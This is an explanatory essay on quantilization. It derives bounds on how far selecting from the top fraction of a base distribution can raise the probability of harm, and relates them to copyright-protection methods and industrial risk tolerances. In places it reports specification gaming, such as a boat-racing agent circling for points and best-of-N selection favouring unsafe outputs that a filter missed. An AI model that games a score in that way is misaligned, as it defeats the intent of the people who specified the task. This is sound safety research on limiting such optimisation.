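# How much selection to allow per decision, given tolerated and base-rate harm probabilities

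## Selecting from a base distribution, and how selection can raise harm

An AI system that plans or acts usually has many options, and the standard rule in AI theory for choosing among them is maximisation, which means scoring every option and taking the one with the highest score. Maximisation works well for the system's designers if the score captures everything they care about, but scores seldom do, and a system that searches hard tends to find options that score well for reasons nobody intended. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, recounts several cases from simulations. A program learning the boat-racing game Coastrunners steered in a small fixed circle to hit a single boost and never completed the race. Simulated creatures selected for walking speed grew large legs and fell over.

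Quantilization is a milder rule. A quantilizer ranks the options by score, as a maximiser does, but then picks at random from the best-scoring fraction, say the top 10%. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, introduced the idea in 2015. *Quantilization*, an index page on the LessWrong forum, dates Taylor's first post to 28 September of that year. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's fuller treatment, presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. A known weakness of satisficing is that an agent that only wants a good-enough result might build a maximiser to get it. A quantilizer will seldom do this if it would be bizarre by ordinary standards, because a quantilizer draws from a range of ordinary actions.

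The designer of a quantilizer has to decide how small a top fraction to sample from. A smaller fraction brings higher scores but exposes the system more to errors in the score.

### A thousand trading plans

A system that invests a fund's money might have 1,000 candidate plans for the coming month and, before assessing their merits, treat each as equally likely. These plans and their probabilities are the *base distribution*. Real base distributions are rarely so even. MIRI suggests weighting each action by how likely a human is to perform it, and Carey takes the distribution from human demonstrations of the task.

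The system ranks the plans by expected profit, which is its *score*, the imperfect measure of how good a plan is. Two of the 1,000 plans would set off a market crash (MIRI's announcement uses the same danger to illustrate what a pure profit-maximiser might do). The crash would ruin people outside the fund, but the score counts only the fund's profit, so it does not penalise either plan for the crash. These two plans make up the *harm event*, the set of actions that would be harmful if taken, whether or not the score, a check or any person identifies them as harmful.

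If the system draws one plan at random from the whole list, it has a 2 in 1,000 (0.2%) chance of picking a harmful one. This probability is the *base harm rate*, p.

Suppose the system now draws only from the most profitable 10% of plans. This is *top-q selection* with q equal to 0.1: the system keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the base distribution and picks from it at random. A hundred plans remain, each with a 1% chance of being picked instead of 0.1%. The probability of harm is zero if neither of the two harmful plans is in the top 100, 1% if one is, and 2% if both are, which is ten times the base harm rate. The factor by which selection raises the probability of harm is the *amplification*. It can't exceed ten here, because choosing from the top tenth under any score makes any event at most ten times as likely.

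The fraction q is a share of probability, so counting actions works only when they are all equally likely. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 6%, 7% and 87%, in descending order of score. A quantilizer choosing from the top 10% takes the first action 60% of the time. It takes the second 40% of the time, because only four of that action's seven percentage points fit inside the top ten, and it never takes the third. Carey's formal definition splits the action at the boundary in this way. At q = 1 the rule reproduces the base distribution, which amounts to imitation. As q approaches zero, the rule approaches maximisation over the actions that the base distribution contains.

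If harm were unrelated to profit, the two harmful plans would fall at random in the fund's ranking. Both would miss the top 100 about 81% of the time, exactly one would land there about 18% of the time, and both would land there about 1% of the time. Selecting on a score unrelated to harm therefore leaves the average risk unchanged at 0.2%.

Selection raises the probability of harm when harmful plans tend to score well. This can happen because a plan can score higher if it isn't constrained by costs the score leaves out. A trading plan may be profitable because it bets on a fall in prices and then causes the fall. In MIRI's medical example, a system with the goal of reducing cancer could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other terminal illness, and an imperfectly specified goal might rate that strategy highly. Such plans are concentrated at the top of the ranking, so harder selection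 picks them more often. If the two crash-causing plans are the two most profitable, drawing from the top ten causes harm 20% of the time, and a maximiser causes harm every time, which is 500 times the base rate.

Careful plans may instead score higher, in which case selection makes the system safer. But designers can rarely tell in advance whether selection will raise or lower harm, because their score leaves out the harms in question. A limit that must hold either way has to assume that selection raises harm.

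All of this assumes that harm is rare in the base distribution. Carey gives a reason to expect this in a companion post, *When to use quantilization* (2019): a teacher may forget to put some possible failures into the reward, but should not leave out mistakes that the teacher often makes. People notice the harms that ordinary behaviour often causes, and can write them into the score. This reasoning is sensible, but it is weaker for common harms that are slow or hard to trace to their cause, because people can cause these for years without noticing.

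### Counting selection in bits

Fractions such as 0.1 and 0.001 become awkward when several rounds of selection follow one another, so it helps to count in *bits of selection*:

b = log₂(1/q)

One bit of selection halves the number of candidates, and each further bit halves what remains. Taking the top tenth by score, and then the top tenth of those by the same score, uses 3.32 + 3.32 = 6.64 bits and leaves the top 1%. A system that uses b bits can multiply an event's probability by at most 2^b. The table converts bits into fractions and shows what happens in the trading example when the two harmful plans have the highest scores.

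| Bits of selection | Fraction kept | Plans left out of 1,000 | Chance of harm if the two harmful plans score highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 | top 50% | 500 | 0.4% |
| 3.32 | top 10% | 100 | 2% |
| 6.64 | top 1% | 10 | 20% |
| 10 | about top 0.1% | 1 | 100% |

The figures in the last row are slightly rounded. Ten bits correspond to 1 in 1,024, while picking the single best of 1,000 equally likely plans takes 9.97 bits, the most selection such a list allows.

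Measuring optimisation in bits predates quantilizers. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposed finding the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one a process achieves, then taking the base-two logarithm of one over that fraction. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) illustrates the measure with the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so reaching it takes 2 bits of optimisation.

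Yudkowsky's number measures the result of a draw, while bits of selection measure the rule used to make it. For example, drawing from the top 10% of the 1,000 plans uses 3.32 bits of selection, but if the draw happens to land on the very best plan, the result counts as nearly 10 bits by Yudkowsky's measure. A limit on risk has to apply to the rule because it has to hold before anyone knows where the draw will land.

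### Choosing among approved plans

One possible way to avoid the problem is to check plans for safety before choosing among them. A research programme called guaranteed safe AI aims to do this with mathematical rigour. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a design with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it. A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* uses the world model to check the system, or a plan it proposes, against the specification, and supplies a quantitative guarantee such as a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) studies a verifier that treats harm as a yes-or-no event and estimates an upper bound on the probability of harm from a proposed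 action. The system would reject the action if the bound were too high.

Suppose the trading system has such a verifier. Its specification caps the fund's borrowing and forbids certain kinds of trade, but the people who wrote it did not think of crashes. The 1,000 plans are the ones that passed, and two of them still cause a crash. The verifier's proofs are correct, but they cover only what is in the specification. If the system then takes the most profitable approved plan, it applies nearly 10 bits of selection with no remaining check that can distinguish the two plans that cause a crash from the rest.

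Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that harm is hard to define formally and that designers will often fall back on proxies that are easier to measure. A proxy may track people's judgements of harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once a system optimises against it. They write that a specification may therefore need to be highly accurate, especially for a system with strong planning abilities. They also rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. Only the top level encodes everything that people might want in every context, so a specification at any lower level could leave something out.

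The same paper proposes specifications that a system can satisfy completely, to relieve optimisation pressure. This helps with the specification itself, since a plan gains nothing by exceeding what the specification requires. But the system must still choose among the plans that pass, and if it chooses by score, the optimisation pressure returns.

Omissions can also enter through the world model, and recent experiments suggest that ordinary checks miss many of them. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) examined 410 world models written by language models. Of the 135 that described games, 134 passed a mechanical audit, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. In open-ended situations, most of the language models left out structure they should have included. The paper argues that a missing stakeholder changes the safety calculation, and that a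 correct planner cannot make up for it. An exact match is a strict standard and some mismatches may be harmless, so these counts do not give a rate of dangerous gaps, but they do show that passing an audit is poor evidence that nothing is missing.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) comes closer to the mechanism. In its experiments, language models translated the rules they were given into working code but did not infer a rule that the experimenters had withheld. Verifiers commonly test such code on randomly sampled play, which seldom reaches the positions where the missing rule matters, but a planner choosing moves to win may steer directly toward them. In Beacon, a minimal game that the researchers built to show the effect, a program with a faulty routine for inferring the game's hidden state passed verification and then lost every game. Like the two harmful trading plans,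 the error was rare under random sampling but frequent under purposeful choice.

A language model can filter its outputs for safety and then return the highest-scoring one that passes. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that this selection can come to favour unsafe outputs that the filter missed, even when such misses are very rare.

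A better specification or a more faithful world model would lower the base harm rate among the plans that reach the final choice, but probably not to zero, and hard selection can turn even a small remaining rate into a high probability of harm. The operator can also limit how much selection the final choice applies. Setting that limit requires the base harm rate, p, and a *tolerated harm rate*, τ, the highest probability of harm that the operator will accept for one decision. In the trading example, ordinary sampling does harm 0.2% of the time, and taking the top plan may do harm every time. About ten bits of selection separate those two policies, and the limit sets how many of those bits one decision may use.

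## Why choosing from the top 2^-b multiplies any probability by at most 2^b

Choosing from the top tenth can make an event at most ten times as likely. To prove this, we first show that selection cannot make any single action more than ten times as likely, then add up the probabilities of the actions in the harm event. The same proof works for any fraction q = 2^-b.

### The proof

Let P₀(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and P_q(a) its probability under top-q selection. We list the actions from highest to lowest score, breaking ties in any fixed order, and add up their base probabilities until the total reaches q. P_q(a) depends on where a falls in this list.

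- An action wholly inside the top fraction has P_q(a) = P₀(a)/q. The base probabilities in the fraction sum to q, and dividing each by q makes them sum to 1.
- An action wholly outside the top fraction has P_q(a) = 0.
- The action at the boundary gets whatever probability remains. If the actions above it have a total base probability of s, it gets (q − s)/q. The running total reaches q at this action, so s + P₀(a) is at least q, which means that q − s is at most P₀(a). Its new probability is therefore at most P₀(a)/q.

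So every action satisfies

P_q(a) ≤ P₀(a)/q

Carey states this as a lemma and proves it in the same way. In the earlier three-action example, the first action reaches this limit, at ten times its base probability. The second straddles the boundary, so its probability is multiplied by only 5.7.

Now let H be the harm event. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of the actions in it, so

P_q(H) = Σ P_q(a) ≤ Σ P₀(a)/q = p/q = 2^b · p

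where both sums run over the actions in H. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the full statement is P_q(H) ≤ min(1, 2^b · p).

These steps don't depend on what the score measures or on whether anyone can recognise a harmful action. The first inequality holds for every action, so the result holds for every set of actions at once, including sets that people think of only after the system has acted. For the trading fund, the same limit covers both a crash and the bankruptcy of a particular supplier.

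The proof requires the system to draw exactly from the top fraction. In Carey's experiments, neural networks learned to imitate the best-scoring demonstrations. Carey warns that a network may do worse than the guarantee if it only approximates the right distribution.

### From events to costs

Many harms come in degrees. Let c(a) be the cost of action a, and suppose that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides of the first inequality by c(a) then keeps its direction, and summing over all actions gives

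expected cost under selection ≤ 2^b × expected cost under the base distribution

MIRI's announcement presents Taylor's result as a bound on average cost, which is at most 10 times that of the base distribution when drawing from the top 10% and at most 100 times when drawing from the top 1%. The bound on the probability of harm is the special case in which harmful actions have a cost of 1 and all others have a cost of 0.

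Suppose each of the fund's two crash-causing plans would cost outsiders $1 billion, 50 of the other plans would cost them $10 million each, and the rest would cost them nothing. A random draw from the 1,000 plans then costs outsiders $2.5 million on average. A random draw from the top 100 costs them at most $25 million on average, and exactly that much if all 52 costly plans are among them.

The same inequality covers actions that only sometimes cause harm. If each plan's cost is its probability of causing a crash, the expected cost is the overall probability of a crash. This works only if a given plan is equally dangerous however the system came to choose it. That condition could fail if other traders copy the fund's trades because they know it selects for profit, since a plan could then move the market more than if it had been chosen at random.

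### When the bound is exact

How far harm actually rises depends on where the harmful actions stand in the ranking. Let f be the share of the harm event's base probability that falls inside the top fraction. Then

P_q(H) = f · p/q, and the amplification is f/q = f · 2^b

Suppose the fund's list grows to 64,000 equally likely plans, of which 64 would cause a crash, so the base harm rate is 0.1%. With 5 bits of selection, the system draws from the top 2,000 plans.

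| Crash-causing plans in the top 2,000 | Share of all such plans (f) | Chance of a crash | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 1/32 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 16 | 1/4 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 64 | 1 | 3.2% | 32 |

In the last row, every harmful plan is in the top fraction, so selection multiplies the chance of a crash by 2^5 = 32, the most the bound allows. In the second row, score and harm are independent, so the top 1/32 of plans contains 1/32 of the harmful ones and the chance of a crash stays at its base rate.

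With further selection, the bound on the probability of a crash reaches its maximum of 1. At 9.97 bits, the top fraction contains only 64 plans, and all of them could be harmful, so a crash could be certain.

A designer who knew f could set a looser limit. But finding f exactly requires identifying the harmful plans, and the designer could then delete them. Tests on samples can estimate f, but a guarantee that doesn't rely on an estimate has to assume f = 1.

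### Why no other rule scores higher under the same guarantee

The proof so far shows that top-q selection keeps every non-negative cost within 1/q times its base value. Taylor also proved a converse, that any selection rule with this guarantee must obey the same cap of P₀(a)/q on the probability of each action a.

The proof supposes that a rule raises the probability of some action a above the cap, P₀(a)/q. It then defines a cost that is 1/P₀(a) for that action and zero for every other. Under the base distribution, the expected cost is P₀(a) × 1/P₀(a) = 1. Under the rule, it is the rule's probability for the action divided by P₀(a), which is more than 1/q because the rule exceeds the cap. The rule therefore fails to keep this expected cost within 1/q times its base value.

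With 1,000 equally likely plans and q = 0.1, each plan's probability is capped at 1%. Suppose a rule picks one plan 2% of the time, and that plan costs $1,000 while the others cost nothing. The expected cost is $1 under the base distribution and $20 under the rule, which exceeds the limit of $10.

When each action's probability is capped, a designer who wants the highest expected score should give the best-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. This procedure is top-q selection. Any rule with a lower expected score gives probability to some action while a higher-scoring one is still below its cap, so moving probability from the first to the second would improve the rule.

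The theorem depends on requiring the guarantee to cover every possible cost, including one that falls entirely on a single action. A designer who could rule out some costs might do better. For example, a designer who knew that two plans do equal harm could move the lower-scoring plan's allowance to the higher-scoring one without weakening the guarantee. Top-q selection is best for a designer without such knowledge, which is roughly the position of someone worried about harms nobody has thought of.

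The converse also covers actions outside the base distribution. If P₀(a) is zero, the cap is zero too, and a rule that takes such an action can cause unlimited harm that the base distribution never causes. Carey points out that this affects methods that pick the single action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to human behaviour. When actions vary continuously, each individual action has a base probability of zero, so a method that always picks one action has no guarantee.

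### When hidden effects can be good as well as bad

The cost bound requires nonnegative costs, but the effects that a score leaves out may include benefits. Carey analyses this case as a *robust reward problem*. An action's true performance is the sum of an explicit reward, which the system can observe, and an implicit reward, which the designer left out. The implicit reward averages at least −L, for some known L, over the human demonstrations that serve as the base distribution. The problem is to find the rule with the best worst-case performance under this condition.

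If the implicit reward is never positive, the hidden loss is never negative, and top-q selection keeps its average within L/q. Carey extends the guarantee to hidden benefits with a known ceiling, M, by measuring how far each action's implicit reward falls short of M. This shortfall is never negative and averages at most L + M in the base distribution, so its average after selection is at most (L + M)/q. The hidden loss is the shortfall minus M, so its average after selection is at most (L + M)/q − M.

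Suppose L is $1 million and the fund chooses from its top 10%. With no hidden benefits, the average hidden loss is at most $10 million. If the ceiling on hidden benefits is $5 million, the limit rises to $55 million. The average loss reaches this limit if one plan in ten does $55 million of hidden damage, the other nine each bring $5 million of hidden benefit, and the damaging tenth has the highest scores. A random draw would lose $1 million on average because the benefits offset most of the damage, but selection keeps only the damaging plans.

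Carey proves that if hidden benefits and losses can be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. Suppose two plans are equally likely under the base distribution, and a rule picks the first 51% of the time. If the first plan does $10 billion of hidden damage and the second brings $10 billion of hidden benefit, a random draw breaks even on average, but the rule loses $200 million on average. If both effects are a thousand times larger, the rule's average loss is too, while the random draw still breaks even. The rule's average loss therefore has no limit, even though the rule departs from the base distribution by only one percentage point.

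Carey also considers hidden losses with a known limit and hidden benefits with none, where top-q selection again loses its advantage. A maximiser can guarantee the highest score minus the largest possible loss, and an imitator can guarantee the average score minus L. One of these guarantees is always at least as good as the guarantee from any intermediate level of selection.

Taylor worried that ordinary actions might have *butterfly effects*, where a small cause eventually leads to a very good or very bad outcome, and that a highly capable system might be able to predict which. The good and bad effects could cancel out across ordinary behaviour, but selection could keep most of the bad ones and lose the good ones. MIRI therefore warns that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

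This objection doesn't affect the bound on the probability of a harm event. An action is either in the event or outside it, so it counts as 1 or 0 in the proof and never as a negative number, whatever benefits other actions bring. In the $55 million example, the probability of picking a damaging plan rises from 10% to 100%, the full tenfold increase that the bound allows. An operator who wants to limit the chance of a market crash can therefore use the bound without knowing anything about hidden benefits.

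This reply is correct, but the bound gives little protection against events that are already common, and losing a benefit is usually one of them. If 30% of ordinary plans happen to steady the market, 70% do not, and about half a bit of selection is enough for the bound on missing that benefit to reach 100%. Butterfly effects might also make serious hidden harm common among ordinary actions, in which case the bound on an event that included all such harm would soon reach 100% too. Operators can get a low base rate by defining harm more narrowly, for example as a crash within the month, but the guarantee then covers only that harm.

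### The same inequality in copyright protection

The inequality also appears in research on generative AI and copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to limit the chance that a model reproduces a copyrighted work from its training data. They compare the model with a "safe" model that never had access to the work. In the strict version of their definition, a model is *k-near access-free* if, for every prompt and every copyrighted work, no output is more than 2^k times as likely as it would be under the safe model for that work. Summing over all outputs that are substantially similar to the work gives

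P(infringing output) ≤ 2^k × P(infringing output from the safe model)

Here the safe model is the base distribution, an infringing output is the harm event, and k takes the place of b. The proof uses no score, only a limit on the largest probability ratio, and top-q selection is one way to obtain that limit.

The bound can be much more useful in copyright than in the trading example because the base rate is often tiny. Vyas and colleagues expect a safe model's chance of reproducing a work by accident to shrink exponentially with the work's length. If that chance is 2^-100, a model within 20 bits of the safe one has a chance of at most 2^-80, which is still negligible. The original trading fund's base harm rate of 0.2% is about 2^-9, so the bound reaches its cap of 1 at about 9 bits, well before 20.

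Vyas and colleagues also give a way to build such a model. The developer splits the training data so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, then trains a model on each half. A combined model gives each output a probability proportional to the lower of the two models' probabilities. In their example, each model recites one memorised work half the time and otherwise produces material that both have learned. The combined model never recites either work, because each work has zero probability under one of the two models. It also stays within one bit of both models, meaning that no output is more than twice as likely under the combined model as under either original.

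A weaker version of the definition limits the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the probability ratio over the model's outputs. This average can be small even if a few outputs have very high ratios. To bound the probability of infringement, Vyas and colleagues therefore also assume that the logarithm is rarely far from its average, and they add the probability that it is far from its average to the bound. If that probability is one in a million, the bound is at least one in a million, however rarely the safe model's outputs infringe.

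*Anchored Decoding* (2026) extends the approach by applying the limit to whole generated texts, measured against a model trained only on permissively licensed material. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) adapts the copyright method to dangerous outputs that no one can detect. Its algorithm combines several models and either produces an output or abstains, with a risk competitive with that of the safest models in the group. It works only if the safe models' outputs overlap.

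The copyright work also shows that the bound can hold without protecting anyone. If a user pastes a copyrighted text into the prompt and asks for a copy, even the safe model will probably comply. The base rate for that prompt is then close to 1, so the bound is useless. Other AI systems have the same problem because some requests make harm much more likely than others. A guarantee for a particular request therefore requires the base harm rate for that request, since an average rate supports only an average guarantee over the same mix of requests.

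The number of bits, k, can depend on the prompt too. Cohen (2026) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that the splitting method can produce a model that recites a training work when a user merely describes its ideas, which copyright does not protect. Suppose one of the two models always recites the work when given such a description, while the other has only a tiny chance of doing so. The work is the only output both models could give, so the combined model always gives it. The inequality still holds, but only because k is very large on that prompt. Vyas and colleagues' method does not fix k in advance, so someone has to check that it stays small on the prompts that matter.

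Cohen's second construction keeps k arbitrarily small on every prompt, measured against a safe model that outputs only coin flips. A user who sends enough prompts can still recover the entire training set with probability above 99%, because each answer can leak up to k bits of it. The inequality limits only a single draw, so a guarantee over many draws must account for the total bits they use.

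## From two harm rates to a number of bits

Selecting with b bits causes harm with a probability of at most 2^b · p. An operator who will accept a probability of at most τ for one decision therefore needs

2^b · p ≤ τ

Dividing by p and taking base-two logarithms gives the *selection budget*, the largest number of bits that keeps the guaranteed probability of harm at or below τ:

b ≤ log₂(τ/p)

Because q = 2^-b, the equivalent limit on the fraction is q ≥ p/τ. The trading fund's base harm rate is 0.2%. If its operator tolerates a 1% chance of a crash, the fund must draw from at least the top 20% of its 1,000 plans, which uses at most 2.32 bits. Even if both crash-causing plans are among those top 200, the chance of picking one of them is 1%.

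Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematics of making AI systems do what their users want, bounds the risk of corruption by its baseline probability, under the user's ordinary behaviour, divided by the fraction selected. Corruption here means that an action manipulates the estimate of success used as the score. If the fraction is only twice the baseline probability, the risk could be as high as 50%, so Kosoy advises a much larger fraction.

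An operator who already knows that a task needs b bits of selection can instead solve for the highest acceptable base harm rate, which is τ · 2^-b. For example, a task that needs 10 bits of selection with a tolerance of 10^-7 requires a base harm rate of about 10^-10 or lower.

### Four worked budgets

| Base harm rate (p) | Tolerated harm rate (τ) | τ/p | Budget in bits | Smallest fraction allowed |
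|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 10^-2 | 10 | 3.32 | top 10% |
| 10^-6 | 10^-4 | 100 | 6.64 | top 1% |
| 10^-9 | 10^-6 | 1,000 | 9.97 | top 0.1% |
| 10^-5 | 10^-6 | 0.1 | −3.32 | none |

The budget depends only on the ratio of the tolerated harm rate to the base rate. If both rates are a million times lower for one system than for another, the two systems get the same budget.

Raising the tolerance tenfold adds log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, to the budget, and raising the base harm rate tenfold removes the same amount. Errors in the inputs have the same effect. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for inspectors from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, warns that estimates of accident frequency may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Underestimating p tenfold would use up the whole budget in the first row, so an operator needs a margin for such errors.

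Rounding up the number of bits can also break the guarantee. The exact budget in the third row is 9.966 bits, and a system that used 9.97 would exceed the tolerance by about 0.3%. Operators can avoid this by setting the fraction directly or rounding the bits down.

The very low base rates in the table require a large or uneven base distribution. If the base distribution is 1,000 equally likely plans, p is either zero or at least 1 in 1,000. One harmful plan on that list makes even a random draw exceed a tolerance of 10^-4. The list would need a billion plans for one harmful plan to give a rate of 10^-9. A language model can have a rate this low because it can produce an enormous number of different texts, many of them very improbable.

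A low rate can also be an average over many lists. If one monthly list in a million contains a harmful plan, and each list has 1,000 plans, the average base harm rate is 10^-9. The guarantee then holds only on average over months.

### Zero, negative and infinite budgets

If τ equals p, the budget is zero bits. The system may draw at random from the whole base distribution, but the bound permits no selection by score.

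If τ is below p, the budget is negative and the formula has no solution, because it would require selecting a fraction greater than one. In the table's last row, even a random draw does harm ten times as often as the operator tolerates. The operator there has to find a base distribution that does harm at most a tenth as often, raise the tolerance, or leave the system unused.

Safety engineers use the inverse of this ratio. According to HSE's guidance on control systems, they estimate the risk from equipment and calculate how far a protective system must reduce it to reach a tolerable level. A budget of −3.32 bits corresponds to a required tenfold reduction in risk.

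If p is zero, the ratio τ/p has no finite value and the budget is unlimited. This is correct if p is truly zero, because selecting from a base distribution that never does harm cannot do harm either. But testing cannot prove that p is zero, and an operator who enters zero without proof removes the limit. If p were 1 in 1,000, a test of 1,000 random draws would still find no harm about 37% of the time. An operator who took that result to mean zero could then maximise, even though the true rate allows only 3.32 bits at a tolerance of 1%.

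A mathematical proof can justify setting p to zero, but only for the harms in its specification. For everything else, the operator has to enter a positive upper limit on p. Similarly, in engineering, HSE accepts no claim better than 10^-9 dangerous failures per hour, even for protective systems of the highest integrity. Where safety depends on a person taking the right action, HSE assumes in its guidance that the person fails about 1 time in 10, or 1 in 100 if the designers have taken exceptional care.

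### Sharing a yearly tolerance among decisions

People usually state a tolerance for harm over a period, such as at most a 1% chance of a serious accident per year, rather than for a single decision. To convert this into a per-decision tolerance τ, the operator needs to know how many decisions the system will make in that period.

Suppose the system makes T decisions, each with a probability of harm of at most τ. The chance that at least one does harm is no greater than the sum of their separate chances:

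P(any harm) ≤ τ + τ + … + τ = T · τ

The sum can overstate the risk, because it counts a year with two harmful decisions twice, but it can't understate it, whether or not the decisions are independent. The tolerance for each decision is therefore the total tolerance divided by T. A total of 1% a year over 100,000 decisions gives τ = 10^-7. If the base harm rate is 10^-9, the budget is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the system may draw from its top 1% each time.

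When decisions are independent and the sum is small, it nearly equals the true chance of any harm. In this example, that chance would be 0.995%, compared with the bound of 1%. If harmful decisions cluster, the chance of a year with any harm may be much lower than 1%, but such a year would contain many harmful decisions. The sum also limits the average number of harmful decisions, here to 0.01 a year, however they cluster. It doesn't include harm that arises only from several decisions in combination.

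Writing τ_year for the yearly tolerance, the budget for each decision is

b ≤ log₂(τ_year/p) − log₂ T

so each doubling of the number of decisions costs one bit. With a yearly tolerance of 1% and a base harm rate of 10^-9, a system that made a single decision a year could use 23.25 bits on it. Making 100,000 decisions takes away 16.61 of those bits and leaves 6.64.

T has to be a limit that the operator enforces. If the operator plans for 100,000 decisions and the system makes 300,000, the chance of harm may reach 3%. Regulators relied on a similar assumed count when they set a well-known figure in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes how British authorities set limits for Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that 10% of these came from the design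 of aircraft systems, which gave a total of 10^-7 per hour. Checking every hazard against this total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each an equal share, 10^-9 per hour. If an aircraft had more than 100, the total could exceed 10^-7 even if each condition stayed within its share.

The operator need not give every decision an equal share. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 decisions are much more important than the rest. If the operator gives them half of the yearly tolerance, each gets 5 × 10^-6, which allows 12.29 bits at the same base harm rate. The other 99,000 decisions still get 5.66 bits each. Compared with equal shares, the important decisions gain 5.64 bits each and the others lose just under one.

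But this concentrates risk in a few decisions, which safety regulators treat with suspicion. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, allows periods of heightened risk if the operator assesses and justifies them. The justification should not rely solely on averaging the risk over a longer period, and operators should not change how often they do something simply to lower the yearly risk figure. By that standard, an operator who gives some decisions more selection needs a reason to think each of them is worth the extra risk.

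### Where tolerated totals come from

Regulators in several industries have published numerical limits. The FAA sorts failure conditions by how severe their effects are and gives each class an allowable average probability per flight hour:

| Severity | Typical effect on people other than the crew | Upper end of the allowable range |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | physical discomfort | about 10^-3 |
| Major | distress, possibly with injuries | about 10^-5 |
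| Hazardous | serious or fatal injury to a small number | about 10^-7 |
| Catastrophic | multiple deaths | about 10^-9 |

The tolerance for each decision is the hourly limit divided by the number of decisions in an hour. Under the limit for catastrophic failures, an AI system that made one decision a second would have a tolerance of 2.8 × 10^-13 per decision.

The FAA does not treat these numbers as goals for accident rates, and it does not accept a calculation alone. If experience shows that a catastrophic failure can happen, a calculated probability of 10^-9 will not satisfy the rule. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe. This requirement would be hard to meet with top-q selection, since picking one bad plan may be enough to cause the harm, however small the chance of picking it.

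Electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant, follow the international standard IEC 61508. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one below. Intertek, which certifies such equipment, reproduces the limits in *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026). For a safety function needed no more than once a year, the probability of failure each time must be below 1 in 10 at SIL 1 and below 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the limits run from 10^-5 dangerous failures per hour at SIL 1 to 10^-8 at SIL 4.

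The first set of limits applies to the chance that a protective system fails once a hazard has arisen, so it can't be used directly as the tolerance for one decision. If a hazard arises once in ten years and a SIL 2 function fails less than 1 time in 100, the accident happens less than once in 1,000 years. An operator who used 1 in 100 as τ for 100,000 decisions a year would be tolerating up to 1,000 harmful decisions a year. The right source for τ is the tolerable accident rate that engineers use to work out the SIL.

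British regulators publish such rates as yearly risks of death. Under the framework ONR uses, a risk above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable for a worker, and a risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable for a member of the public. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both. For accidents at a nuclear site that would kill 100 or more people through radiation, the corresponding levels are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

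The separate limit for large accidents is necessary because a limit on each person's risk does not restrict the total number of deaths. If a system exposed a million people to a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, it would meet the limit for every one of them and still kill 100 people a year on average. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a critique of how AI companies discuss risk, distinguishes *individual risk*, the yearly chance that one person dies, from *societal risk*, the chance of an event with many deaths. An operator whose system could cause both needs a tolerance for each. Safety consultants often complain that such figures are misused, and Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues make this complaint about their own industry in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

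British law requires companies to keep reducing a risk that falls between the unacceptable and broadly acceptable levels until it is as low as reasonably practicable. HSE takes this to mean that a company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. An operator under this rule may therefore have to use much less selection than its budget allows.

Suppose a system that uses its full budget could cause up to 0.01 deaths a year on average. Giving up one bit halves that limit, preventing up to 0.005 deaths a year. HSE values preventing a death at about £1 million, so giving up the bit is worth at most £5,000 a year. When a risk is close to unacceptable, HSE expects a company to refuse a safety measure only if the measure costs at least ten times its benefit. On these figures, the operator should give up the bit unless keeping it earns more than about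 £50,000 a year.

This calculation treats the bound as the actual risk, which is stricter than British practice. ONR compares its limits with best estimates because the framework grew out of industrial experience, whereas 2^b · p is the worst case over every possible ranking. If p is right, an operator who compares the worst case with these limits will usually be safer than the regulator requires.

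It is less clear whether limits from one industry suit another. According to a public ONR guide to tolerability, the limits for nuclear risk do not apply exactly to every other risk, because hazards differ and people accept some more readily than others. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise finds no single method that fits all industries. It describes how the US Food and Drug Administration assesses medical devices in trials by combining the likelihood of a malfunction, the likelihood that the malfunction harms a patient, and the number of patients exposed. For an AI system, the number of decisions corresponds to the number of patients exposed.

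### Numerical limits for AI

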